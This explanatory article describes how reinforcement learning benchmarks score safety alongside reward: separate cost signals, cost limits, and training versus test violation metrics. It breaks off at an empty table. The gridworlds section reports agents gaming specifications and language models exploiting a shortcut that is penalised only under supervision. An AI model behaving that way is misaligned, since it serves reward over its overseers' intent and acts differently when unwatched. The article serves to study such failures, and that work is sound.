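# Scoring safety alongside performance in reinforcement learning benchmarks

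## What reinforcement learning benchmarks measure and why safety was left out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and after each action it receives a number that rates the result. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The best-known benchmarks score how well the agent eventually does the task and how quickly it learns. They usually don't separately score the damage it does while learning. Since about 2016, some researchers have been trying to add a separate measure of this damage.

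Suppose a small wheeled robot has to carry a box across a room, with a vase in its direct path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses much the same example. At each step the robot observes its surroundings and takes an action, such as rolling one tile forward. It then receives a *reward*, such as minus 1 for every step and plus 50 for arriving. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the robot arrives or time runs out. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, which is close to random early on. The *algorithm* is the procedure that keeps adjusting the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

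Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour around the vase takes 14. The direct route earns 50 − 10 = 40 and the detour earns 50 − 14 = 36. A good algorithm will find the direct route and knock over the vase in every episode, and it will rank above a worse algorithm that gets stuck on the detour and leaves the vase intact.

### The two standard scores

An agent's *return* is the total reward it collects in one episode, so the two routes have returns of 40 and 36. Most environments involve chance, so researchers report the average return over many episodes. *Sample efficiency* is how much return an algorithm reaches for a given amount of interaction with the environment. An algorithm that finds the direct route after 500 episodes is more sample-efficient than one that takes 50,000, even if both end up with the same policy.

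Much of the pattern goes back to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which introduced software that turns Atari 2600 games into reinforcement learning tasks. The software reads the score from the game and typically gives the agent the change in score from one frame to the next as reward. In the paper's experiments, each learning algorithm trained on a game for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more with learning switched off. The reported result was the average score over those 500 episodes, so nothing that happened during training counted towards it.

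*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung et al., 2016) put Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks behind one programming interface and opened a website with public scoreboards. It proposed judging an algorithm by its final performance, meaning average reward per episode once learning is complete, and by the time it takes to learn. It stressed learning time because enough computation can raise final performance, at which point the comparison is between computing resources rather than algorithms. One simple measure it suggested was the number of episodes until average performance passes a threshold, such as 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves.

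Safety was not scored, and the OpenAI Gym interface had no obvious place for it. At each step, the environment returns an observation, one reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a dictionary for miscellaneous information. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to that interface, which still returns one reward per step.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that have to balance, swim, walk or run, made the scores easier to read. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, kept the reward at every step between 0 and 1 in all the benchmark tasks and fixed the episode at 1,000 steps, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000. For the cheetah, a two-legged runner, the reward at forward speed v (in metres per second) is

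r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1)).

A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second for a whole episode scores 500, whether it moves smoothly or slams its joints at every stride. Tassa and colleagues plotted the mean return over all tasks against the amount of data and against wall-clock time. D4PG, the newest of their three algorithms, did best on everything except data efficiency in the first 10 million steps, where the older DDPG did better. So which algorithm was best depended on the training budget, even without considering safety. The suite is still in use, and *V-Simba* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark but leaves out its easy tasks.

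### Why nobody scored harm

The papers behind these three benchmarks do not discuss leaving out safety, so the reasons have to come partly from later authors and partly from how the benchmarks work.

The best documented reason safety was left out is that training took place in simulators. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute most of the field's successes to simulators, where agents can try things "without meaningful consequences". Amodei and colleagues had made the same point about Atari, where at worst the agent loses some points or takes damage from an enemy, whereas a real robot helicopter can fly into the ground. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm learns faster has little reason to record the damage an agent does in a simulator.

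Games also come with a score, so a researcher who uses it does not have to decide which outcomes are good or harmful. This is a fairly safe inference from the design of the Arcade Learning Environment.

A single score is also convenient. Bellemare and colleagues complained that a large table of results "does not easily permit comparison between algorithms", and they proposed ways of rescaling and averaging scores over 55 games. They had only one score per game. Adding a safety score would double the table and, worse, could leave two algorithms unranked, since one may earn more reward while the other commits fewer violations. This may have put people off scoring safety, though that is again an inference. Some recent benchmark designers are wary of single scores. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of operations research problems, warns that merging reward and violations into one figure can hide the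 trade-off between them.

The last reason is more philosophical. The *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors made a similar claim in 2021. They wrote that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", a passage that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. On this view, a benchmark needs no safety score because a well-designed reward already subtracts harm.

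A penalty works when there is only one vase. If breaking it loses the robot 5 points, the direct route earns 35 and the detour scores higher. If it loses only 3 points, the direct route earns 37 and the robot still breaks the vase. The penalty has to exceed 4 points, which is easy to calculate because both routes and their lengths are known. Ray and colleagues point out that in a realistic task a designer cannot calculate the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Something like the second failure appears in the Atari results. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and two other games, a policy that essentially did not play beat every learning algorithm because it never lost a point. Amodei and colleagues also point out that a designer cannot list everything in the room that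 the robot might break and set a penalty for each.

### Cost as a separate signal

The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and record harm in a second signal, called the *cost*. In its simplest form, the cost at step t, written c_t, is 1 if the agent did something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. The sum of the costs over an episode is then the number of unsafe steps, just as the sum of the rewards is the return.

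A person then chooses a *cost limit*, d, the largest average cost per episode that the benchmark accepts as safe. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost per episode. *Constrained reinforcement learning* is the search for the policy that earns the most return while keeping its expected cost at or below the limit:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

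A policy that meets the condition is called *feasible*. Ray and colleagues took this formulation from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, and proposed it as the standard for work on safe learning.

Both J_r and J_c are averages, so a policy can meet the limit and still break the vase in some episodes. Suppose breaking the vase has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, or one broken vase in ten episodes. The direct route has a return of 40 and a cost of 1, so it exceeds the limit. The detour has a return of 36 and a cost of 0, so it is feasible. But a robot that takes the direct route in one episode out of ten, at random, and the detour in the rest has a higher expected return of 36.4. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1, which is still within the limit. Harm below the limit is not penalized, so an optimal policy will cause as much as the limit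 allows if that raises its return. Setting d to zero prevents this.

The example also bears on the reward hypothesis, because no fine makes the one-in-ten policy the uniquely best choice. If the fine is below 4 points, the robot does best always to go straight. If it is above 4, the robot does best always to go round, and at exactly 4 every mixture of the two earns 36. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this argument more generally, using a two-state problem in which every policy that does not randomise falls short of the best feasible one. It concludes that even the correct penalty weight does not reliably recover the solution of the constrained problem.

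Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Here, A can be the detour (return 36), B a slower detour (return 30) and C the direct route, with every feasible policy ranked above every infeasible one. A lottery that picks C at most one time in ten is feasible and earns at least 36, so it ranks above B. A lottery that picks C more often breaks the limit, so it ranks below B. Since no lottery is exactly as good as B, continuity fails and no reward function can reproduce the ranking.

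This argument perhaps doesn't carry much weight by itself. A defender of single rewards could reply that a sharp limit is a strange thing to want, and that nobody really thinks 0.10 broken vases acceptable and 0.11 intolerable. The practical argument is stronger. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark that Ray and colleagues built, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With an ordinary reward, the designer sets the fine in advance and finds out afterwards how many collisions result. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable collision rate instead, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

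Even if the reward hypothesis is true, a benchmark that adds performance and safety into a single return leaves readers unable to separate the two or weight them differently. A return of 35, for example, might mean a run with no safety violations that was one step longer than the detour, or a direct run with a penalty of 5.

### Early calls for safety measurement

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, listed five practical problems that could cause accidents. One was safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error must try actions whose results it cannot foresee, and some of them do damage. Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers often handle this by hand, for instance by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it comes too near the ground, but that this works only when the designers can anticipate everything that might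 go wrong. They suggested benchmarking agents on a suite of toy environments with many kinds of pitfall. In their sketch, though, harm was still part of the reward, since an unwary agent that fell into a pit would receive "extremely negative reward".

A year later, a DeepMind team built such a suite. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight kinds of safety problem as worlds of at most 10 by 10 tiles. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden *performance function* that scores what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be moved back. The reward includes no penalty for this, but the performance function deducts 10 points. In another, a boat earns 3 points of reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect them by moving back and forth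 over a single tile, but the performance function counts only progress around the track.

Leike and colleagues called a task a specification problem if the reward function and the hidden function differ, and a robustness problem if they agree but something else makes the task hard. They trained two algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. In the box, boat and two other specification worlds, both algorithms earned high reward but scored poorly on the hidden function. The island world, a robustness problem, tested safe exploration. The agent had to reach a goal without touching water, even during training, and was given its distance from the water at every step. Both algorithms learned the task and so succeeded by the usual scores, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

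Leike and colleagues defended scoring agents on a function they cannot see, which may seem unfair, on the grounds that real rewards are often incomplete in just this way. They accepted that the agents were not at fault, since nobody had designed them for these problems. A more important limitation for scoring is that the performance function combines the task and safety into a single number, so an agent that does nothing, and therefore harms nothing, can score below one that finishes the job unsafely. The hidden function exposes a gap but does not measure how much harm occurred. Leike and colleagues also warned that a test suite can show that a problem is present but can never prove it absent.

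The gridworlds are still in use. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted them to text and gave them to four language models from 2025 without telling the models the goal. In a world where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. Because withholding the goal makes the results harder to interpret, they also told one model to complete laps of the boat track. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still far below the 48 that another model reached without being told. High hidden scores could also be misleading. One model scored very well on not resisting shutdown, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an item to pick up.

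Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, completed the separation of reward and safety. Its simulated robots move through clutter and receive a reward and a cost at every step, with the cost stored in the dictionary that Gym had reserved for miscellaneous information. Ray and colleagues asked researchers to report the final policy's return, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. Newer suites also keep reward and cost separate. *CRAX* (2026) plots them side by side and includes an unconstrained baseline, an algorithm that learns from reward alone, to show roughly what return is possible when safety is ignored.

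Ray and colleagues also addressed the main objection to their approach, that constraints only move the difficulty, because somebody still has to write the cost function and a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They answered that cost functions, like rewards, can come from human judgements, and conjectured that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. They may well be right about learning the rule, but that does not help a benchmark whose cost function counts only broken vases and so assigns zero cost to a robot that gouges the wall.

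## Deciding what counts as a safety violation

A cost signal is code that checks the state of the simulator after every step and returns a number. Before writing it, a benchmark designer has to decide which events to count, how much each one adds and how to total them. These choices can change which algorithm looks safest.

The designer also has to choose between counting harm and counting danger. Ray and colleagues follow safety engineers, who try to keep a system out of circumstances that lead to harm, so driving a robot through a danger zone counts as a violation even if it hits nothing. They reject defining an agent as safe if it can reverse every mistake. That is a good rule of thumb for some robots, but it also rules out good actions that are irreversible.

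### Safety Gym's robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels, which it must coordinate to turn and to go straight. Doggo has four legs and twelve controls, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it drives to a series of positions, in Button it presses whichever button the simulator highlights, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and lets a researcher check whether an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 adds some unsafe elements and level 2 adds many more. That makes 27 environments, 18 of which have a cost.

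There are five kinds of unsafe element:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not
- vases, which are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move
- pillars, which are rigid and fixed in place
- buttons, which count as unsafe when the robot presses the wrong one
- gremlins, which are moving objects that it has to keep away from.

By default, the cost is binary (1 or 0 per step). The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so to keep the cost low, an agent has to learn to detect the hazards with its sensors rather than memorise one safe route.

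The software reports a separate cost for each kind of element, plus an aggregate. Ray and colleagues leave the cost limit to the user. In their own experiments, they used a single cost signal, which was 1 if anything unsafe happened at that step, so a robot that touched a vase while standing in a hazard incurred a cost of 1, not 2. They set the limit at 25 per episode. Since an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a robot could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and stay within the limit.

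Level 1 of Goal also contains one vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, and level 1 of Push contains one such pillar. A policy that hits the vase in every episode can therefore still record zero cost. This is deliberate and documented, but it would mislead anyone who read the cost as a measure of all the damage done.

### Binary and graded costs

A binary cost gives a total that is easy to interpret and suits human judges. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri argue in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) that people find it more natural to call something safe or unsafe than to give it a number, and that they are less consistent when they give numbers.

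The drawback of a binary cost is that it measures how long the agent was unsafe but not how badly. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard for ten steps gets the same cost as one that spends ten steps at its centre. Touching 25 vases for one step each adds the same cost as slowly crossing a hazard for 25 steps. These two cases may not be equally bad, but the total doesn't show which happened.

*CRAX* uses graded costs for some of its tasks. If a robot is at distance d_i from the centre of a round hazard with radius r_i, the cost is

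c = k · max(0, 1 − d_i/r_i),

where k is a fixed weight. The cost is zero at the edge, k at the centre and k/2 halfway in. For a two-legged walker that has to place its feet between hazards, CRAX squares the depth, so a foot halfway in costs only a quarter of the maximum.

With a graded cost, the total no longer gives the number of unsafe steps. If k = 1, a total of 25 could mean 25 steps at the centre of a hazard or 250 steps a tenth of the way in. A graded cost can also make the safe behaviour easier to learn, since it falls as the agent moves in the right direction. CRAX uses one to encourage a humanoid to crouch under a low ceiling. So changing from a binary to a graded cost changes the benchmark's difficulty as well as its units. To get the benefits of both, a designer could train on the graded cost and log the number of unsafe steps.

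### Limits on position, speed, contact and posture

All of Safety Gym's unsafe elements are things or places to avoid. CRAX has five types of constraint, some of which concern how the robot moves:

| Constraint | When the agent incurs a cost | Form | What the cost ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | It hits a solid obstacle or enters a danger zone | Binary for collisions, graded for round zones | Speed on impact |
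| Velocity | It exceeds a speed limit | Binary by default | How far over the limit it is, and whether anything is nearby |
| Height | It rises above a ceiling | Graded | Anything it does below the ceiling |
| Contact | A restricted foot touches the floor | Binary | The force of the step |
| Boundary | It leaves the permitted region | Binary | How far outside it goes |

These limits don't always have much to do with danger. CRAX sets each speed limit as a percentage of the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches: 100% at level 1, 75% at level 2 and 50% at level 3. For the four-legged Ant, the limits are 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second. This method raises difficulty steadily across very different bodies, but 1.31 metres per second is not a threshold for injury.

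The contact constraint is further still from ordinary safety. It requires a six-legged robot to walk with at least two feet off the ground, although a foot touching the floor is not dangerous. The task is a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can obey a restriction that interferes with its goal, but a weaker test of whether it would avoid damage. An average over all eight CRAX tasks combines these two abilities in one score.

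### One limit or several

Counting every kind of violation in one total treats them as interchangeable. Suppose a delivery robot spends 20 steps on a wet floor in one episode and bumps into a person for one step in another. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the first episode looks 20 times worse.

Events can be weighted by severity, but the weight and the cost limit together then set an acceptable rate of injury, whether or not the designer worked it out. If a bump has a cost of 100 and the limit is an average of 25 per episode, a robot that does nothing else wrong can bump into someone in one episode out of four. Lowering that to one in a hundred requires a weight of 2,500. The designer still has to choose the right penalty, now inside the cost function.

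Separate limits avoid the problem. The general form of constrained reinforcement learning that Ray and colleagues set out allows any number of cost functions c_1, ..., c_k, each with its own limit:

J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for i = 1, ..., k.

The designer can then allow 25 steps on the wet floor and no bumps at all. However, Ray and colleagues used a single limit in their experiments, and others have done the same. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) has 16 environments that combine four robots with four tasks. In the Run task, the robot incurs costs for leaving the track and for going too fast, and these are added into one total. Gronauer left multiple cost signals to future work because they make training more complex. They also make ranking harder, since one algorithm may meet only the speed limit and another only the track limit. Recording each cost separately takes little extra work, though,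 even if the algorithm trains on the total.

A limit also means different things in different tasks. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle task, the limit is 25 for every robot, but an episode lasts 250 steps for the ball and 1,000 for the ant. If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit, the ball can spend 10% of an episode outside the safe zone and the ant only 2.5%. In Gather, where robots collect apples and avoid bombs, the limit is 0.2, or roughly one bomb every five episodes.

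### Whether any violations are acceptable

Ray and colleagues defend a positive limit because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive limits for things like battery use and wear, but not where a violation would be catastrophic. They argue that any collision with a person is unacceptable, and that a limit of 25 turns the definition of the problem into a setting that researchers tune.

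They set the limit to zero and report the share of episodes with no violation. This can reveal differences between algorithms with similar average costs. On the level 2 version of Point Goal, their algorithm had an average cost of 18. TRPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost with a weight that it adjusts during training, had an average of 17. Both would pass the usual limit of 25, but 32% of their algorithm's episodes contained a violation, compared with 21% for TRPO-Lagrangian. The episodes with violations were worse under TRPO-Lagrangian, with an average cost of about 81, compared with about 56 for their algorithm.

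The share of clean episodes has the opposite weakness, since it counts a one-step brush the same as a long crash. A strict zero limit would also do little to rank algorithms on the harder tasks, because Wagner and colleagues found none that came close to perfect safety on them. Whether zero is the right limit depends on what a circle on the simulator's floor is supposed to represent, since driving through one is not in itself a catastrophe. The average cost and the share of clean episodes are both easy to compute, so a benchmark can report both.

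### Testing whether reward and safety conflict

A safety violation is only worth scoring separately if avoiding it in some way conflicts with earning reward. If the detour around the vase were shorter than the direct route, every good algorithm would learn to take it. The best-performing algorithm would then also be the safest, and a separate safety score would add no information.

The usual test is to train an unconstrained baseline and see whether it breaks the limit. Ray and colleagues included two such algorithms, PPO and TRPO, to show that their environments were not trivially safe, and found that both earned high returns by behaving unsafely. Gronauer found that TRPO exceeded the cost limit in all 16 Bullet-Safety-Gym environments, by a factor of 2.47 to 38.9.

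How far an agent exceeds the cost limit doesn't show how much return it must give up to be safe. In Ant Run, TRPO had 38.9 times the permitted cost, yet the best constrained algorithm achieved 63% of TRPO's return while staying within the limit. In Car Reach, TRPO had only 5.66 times the permitted cost, but no constrained algorithm achieved more than 4% of its return. A task like Car Reach is nearly as uninformative as one with no conflict between return and safety, because all the safe algorithms achieve very little.

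Some CRAX environments fail the test. The cost limit is 25 in all of them. In level 1 of Humanoid Height, where a humanoid has to move forward under a ceiling, PPO had an average cost of 20.2 without any information about the ceiling. In Walker Pathway, where the hazards are underfoot, its cost was 15.0 at level 1 and 21.8 at level 2. CRAX counts a win for the algorithm with the highest return among those within the limit, and the summary gives PPO two wins, in Humanoid Height at level 1 and Walker Pathway at level 2, where it was safe by accident. In Humanoid Height, lowering the ceiling from 1.30 to 1.15 metres at level 2 was enough to fix this, and PPO's cost rose to 52.1.

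The result also depends on the choice of baseline. *CRAX* includes a second unconstrained algorithm, SAC, which broke the limit in the same level 1 version of Humanoid Height. There may be a conflict in that task that PPO did not learn enough to run into. One unconstrained algorithm staying within the limit is weak evidence that a task is harmless, so it makes sense to train at least two.

A baseline that breaks the limit can also mislead, by overstating the conflict between safety and performance. In the level 2 version of Point Goal in CRAX, PPO had a return of 30.0 and a cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS, a constrained algorithm, had a return of 73.3 and a cost of 24.6. PPO was the baseline meant to show what return is possible when safety is ignored, but the safe policy's return was more than twice as high. This may be because level 2 adds solid obstacles that block the robot as well as adding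 to its cost, so learning to avoid them also helps with the task. Whatever the reason, PPO's violations there reflect a poor policy at least as much as a trade-off.

Changing the limit gives a more direct check. If safety conflicts with performance, a tighter limit should lower the return. CRAX tested this for PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

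### Can cost functions be learned from people?

Every choice so far has been a person's guess about what matters, which is why critics object that constraints only move the specification problem. The objection is strongest outside simple simulations. As Chirra and colleagues point out, a cost function for a self-driving car would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and much else, and people disagree about some of it. (SafeLife, a benchmark for side effects, tries to avoid listing harms one by one.)

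Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms can learn costs from people and that "don'ts" should carry over to new tasks better than "dos". They reasoned that separating the two narrows what the algorithm has to search for. They did not test these claims, but later work allows a partial check.

Chirra and colleagues tested whether an algorithm can learn the cost function from feedback. In their method, an evaluator reviews segments of an agent's behaviour and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A neural network learns from these labels to predict which individual steps are unsafe, and the agent trains on those predictions. In 7 of 11 environments, the agent reached roughly 80% or more of the return of the best run with the true cost function. In Point Goal, with a cost limit of 40, it had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, against 26.2 and 34.2 with the true cost function.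 It did worse in Point Push, where its return was 2.7, against 6.0 with the true cost function.

These are good results, but the evaluator was a script that read the labels off the true cost function. Real people make mistakes and disagree, as Chirra and colleagues acknowledge. In the Goal and Push tasks, the script labelled every step because the robot touches small obstacles so briefly, and that would be a lot of work for a person. Human data is still scarce. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard, 40 for each of four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. It reports finding no earlier public set of human demonstrations for those tasks.

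The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained agents to be safe in one set of tasks, then used what the agents had learned to restrict their behaviour in modified tasks. In simulated navigation, walking and handling objects, these agents had substantially fewer accidents, such as falling over or dropping something, than agents trained with earlier methods.

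A more direct test gave a worse result. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, used demonstrations from agents trained with the true cost to infer constraints in one Safety Gym task, then applied those constraints in another. The two tasks, Goal and Push, have the same hazards, so the correct constraints are the same. With constraints learned in Goal, the Point robot had a true cost of 54.5 in Push, compared with 26.2 with constraints learned in Push. Constraints learned in Push were too strict for Goal, where the robot's reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5.

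This is a problem for the conjecture, because staying out of a circle on the floor is about as simple as a prohibition can be. The likely reason is that the method treats behaviour that never appears in the demonstrations as potentially forbidden. Its inputs include the robot's speed and acceleration as well as its distance from hazards, so it may have learned the Push demonstrators' habits as safety rules. Baert and colleagues had more success when they changed the robot and kept the task, but the results were uneven. In Goal, Point earned a reward of 12.2 with constraints learned from Car, while Car earned only 4.9 with constraints learned from Point, compared with 15.1 with its own.

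Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, identify a deeper problem with learning from safe demonstrations, which is that they cannot distinguish a rule against crashing from a rule against every situation in which a crash is inevitable. A car heading for a tree too fast to stop has not crashed yet, but a good driver never gets into that situation, so the best driving is the same under both rules. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the algorithm learns the broader rule, which depends on the demonstrator's brakes and steering. The learned rule would be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lenient for a heavy truck.

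Labels avoid this difficulty because an evaluator can mark the crash itself. That may be why Chirra and colleagues could transfer a learned cost from Point to Doggo, a robot that moves very differently, with a modest loss. Doggo's return in Goal was 1.20 with the transferred cost and 1.45 with the true one. They also left the robot's motion out of the cost function's inputs, so the function could not learn how Point brakes or turns.

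Demonstrations from several tasks might also help, since habits specific to one task would not appear in the others. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) derives conditions under which a constraint learned this way guarantees safety on new tasks, but does not account for errors from limited data.

So the first half of the reply holds up fairly well in simulation, but the second half depends heavily on how the algorithm learns the rule. Benchmarks still need a hand-written cost. Chirra and colleagues and Baert and colleagues could tell how good their learned costs were only because Safety Gym and its successor had a true cost to compare them with.

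## Measuring violations during training and after it

A benchmark needs to measure both how safe the final policy is and how much harm the agent did while learning it. An algorithm can cause a great deal of damage before it reaches a safe policy, or learn fairly cautiously and still end up with a policy that breaks the cost limit.

Whether violations during training or after it matter more depends on where the agent learns. If a company trains a warehouse robot in a simulator, then switches learning off and installs the finished policy, only that policy's safety counts, because simulated collisions hurt nobody. If the robot learns on the warehouse floor instead, collisions during training are real, and an excellent final policy doesn't undo them. Some machines also keep learning after installation because their surroundings change. They never have a final policy, so the training record is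 the only basis for judging their safety.

Ray and colleagues expected more training to move to real machines, because good simulators of people and other complex systems are hard to build. Their benchmark runs in a simulator, so violations during training stand in for those that would happen on real hardware. For that purpose, they argue, a measure has to count everything the agent did in training, rather than its behaviour in separate tests. Tests can miss violations that happen in training, because agents explore by trying random actions and testers often switch those off.

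*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate sets of measures for training and testing, and reports that each reveals details the other misses. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) show how much training and test results can differ in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. In their Circle2D task, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is off limits and each step inside the forbidden area has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 50 steps, and its total cost should not exceed 5. On the hardest level, they compared CPO, which tries to keep every policy update within the limit, with WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worse half of outcomes. Both had a cost rate of 0.11 in training, but WCSAC's final policy had an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's had 8.28, which is above the limit.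 These are averages over only three training runs, but the gap is large.

### Final cost, cost rate and cost above the limit

Write C_i for the total cost of episode i, and d for the cost limit. The *final episode cost* is the average over M test episodes with the finished policy:

final cost = (C_1 + C_2 + ... + C_M) / M.

*CRAX* uses 128 test episodes, which can easily miss an accident that happens once in a thousand episodes. Eckel and colleagues used 100 for Circle2D and only 10 for their larger tasks. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) take their final figures from the last 100 of 500 training epochs, so the "final" cost covers the last fifth of training. An epoch is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy. They also report the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This protects an average return from outliers,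 but the highest quarter matters most in a safety measure.

For harm during training, the simplest measure is the *cost rate*:

ρ_c = (all cost during training) / (all training steps).

With a binary cost, this is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe. It makes no reference to the limit. Three other measures do, and they apply equally well to training episodes and test episodes. For N episodes, they are:

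- the *share over the limit*, V = (number of episodes with C_i > d) / N
- the *size of violation*, S, which is the average of C_i − d over only the episodes that exceed the limit
- the *mean excess*, E, which is the average of max(0, C_i − d) over all N episodes.

The mean excess is the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity (E = V × S). If a tenth of the episodes exceed the limit by an average of 50, the mean excess is 5.

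A final policy that looks safe on average can still exceed the cost limit in many episodes. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested final policies on a simulated swimmer with a speed limit. One version of TRPO had an average cost of 21.3, but 38% of its episodes went over the cost limit. Another version had an average cost of 19.0, and only 12% of its episodes went over.

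It helps to check which episodes an average covers. Zhang and colleagues define the magnitude of violations as an average over the violating episodes (S), but their published figures look more like an average over all episodes (E). In their Racecar Goal task, one algorithm exceeded the limit in 75.3% of training episodes, with a magnitude of 19.93 and an average cost of 42.57. Their other results imply a limit of 25. If 19.93 were S, the mean excess over all episodes would be 0.753 × 19.93 = 15.0, and the average cost would be at most 25 + 15.0 = 40.0. The reported average cost is higher, so 19.93 is probably E.

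Ray and colleagues rescale the excess of the final policy so that they can average it over different environments. They divide it by the excess of PPO, their unconstrained baseline:

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(ε, J_c,PPO − d), with ε = 0.000001.

With a limit of 25, if PPO has a cost of 65 and a constrained algorithm has a cost of 35, the constrained algorithm has a normalised violation of 10/40 = 0.25. The tiny ε prevents division by zero, but the result can be enormous when PPO stays within the limit. PPO did so in the easiest Humanoid Height task in *CRAX*, where the limit was 25, so a constrained algorithm with a cost of 26 there would have a normalised violation of one million. A single result like that would dominate any average, so the formula is usable only where the baseline clearly breaks the limit.

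### The argument for cost rate

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial", but they give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe events happened. They find the rate more intuitive than the total cost, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also has a simple relation to the limit. If an average episode lasts T steps, the average training episode met the limit exactly when ρ_c × T ≤ d. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

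They also defend counting all costs, including those within the limit, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. This is a good argument against relying on mean excess alone. An agent with a cost of 24 in every episode has a mean excess of zero under a limit of 25, but it takes 24,000 unsafe steps over 1,000 episodes.

One weakness of cost rate, which Ray and colleagues acknowledge, is that a much longer run can average away early harm. If an agent does all its damage in the first million steps, its cost rate halves by step two million, although the damage is the same. Results from training on a real machine should therefore include the total cost as well.

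The other weakness is that cost rate can't distinguish a run whose cost swings widely from one whose cost is steady. Ray and colleagues consider the swinging run clearly worse because it is unstable, but they think cost rate is a good measure on balance.

Swings of this kind are common in the algorithms that safety benchmarks compare. After each round of training, a Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty weight λ:

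new λ = old λ + α × (J_c − d),

where α is a small step size and λ never falls below zero. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time the cost has fallen back to the limit, λ may be much too large, so the agent becomes overcautious and its cost drops far below the limit. Then λ shrinks, the agent grows careless and the cycle starts again. Zhang and colleagues blame this delay for the repeated violations of Lagrangian methods, and their own method is an attempt to correct it.

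### Three training runs with the same cost rate

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Three training runs each last 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with binary costs and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

- Run A has a cost of 25 in every episode.
- Run B has a cost of 250 in every tenth episode and 0 in the rest.
- Run C has a cost of 50 in each of the first 500 episodes and 0 afterwards.

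| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
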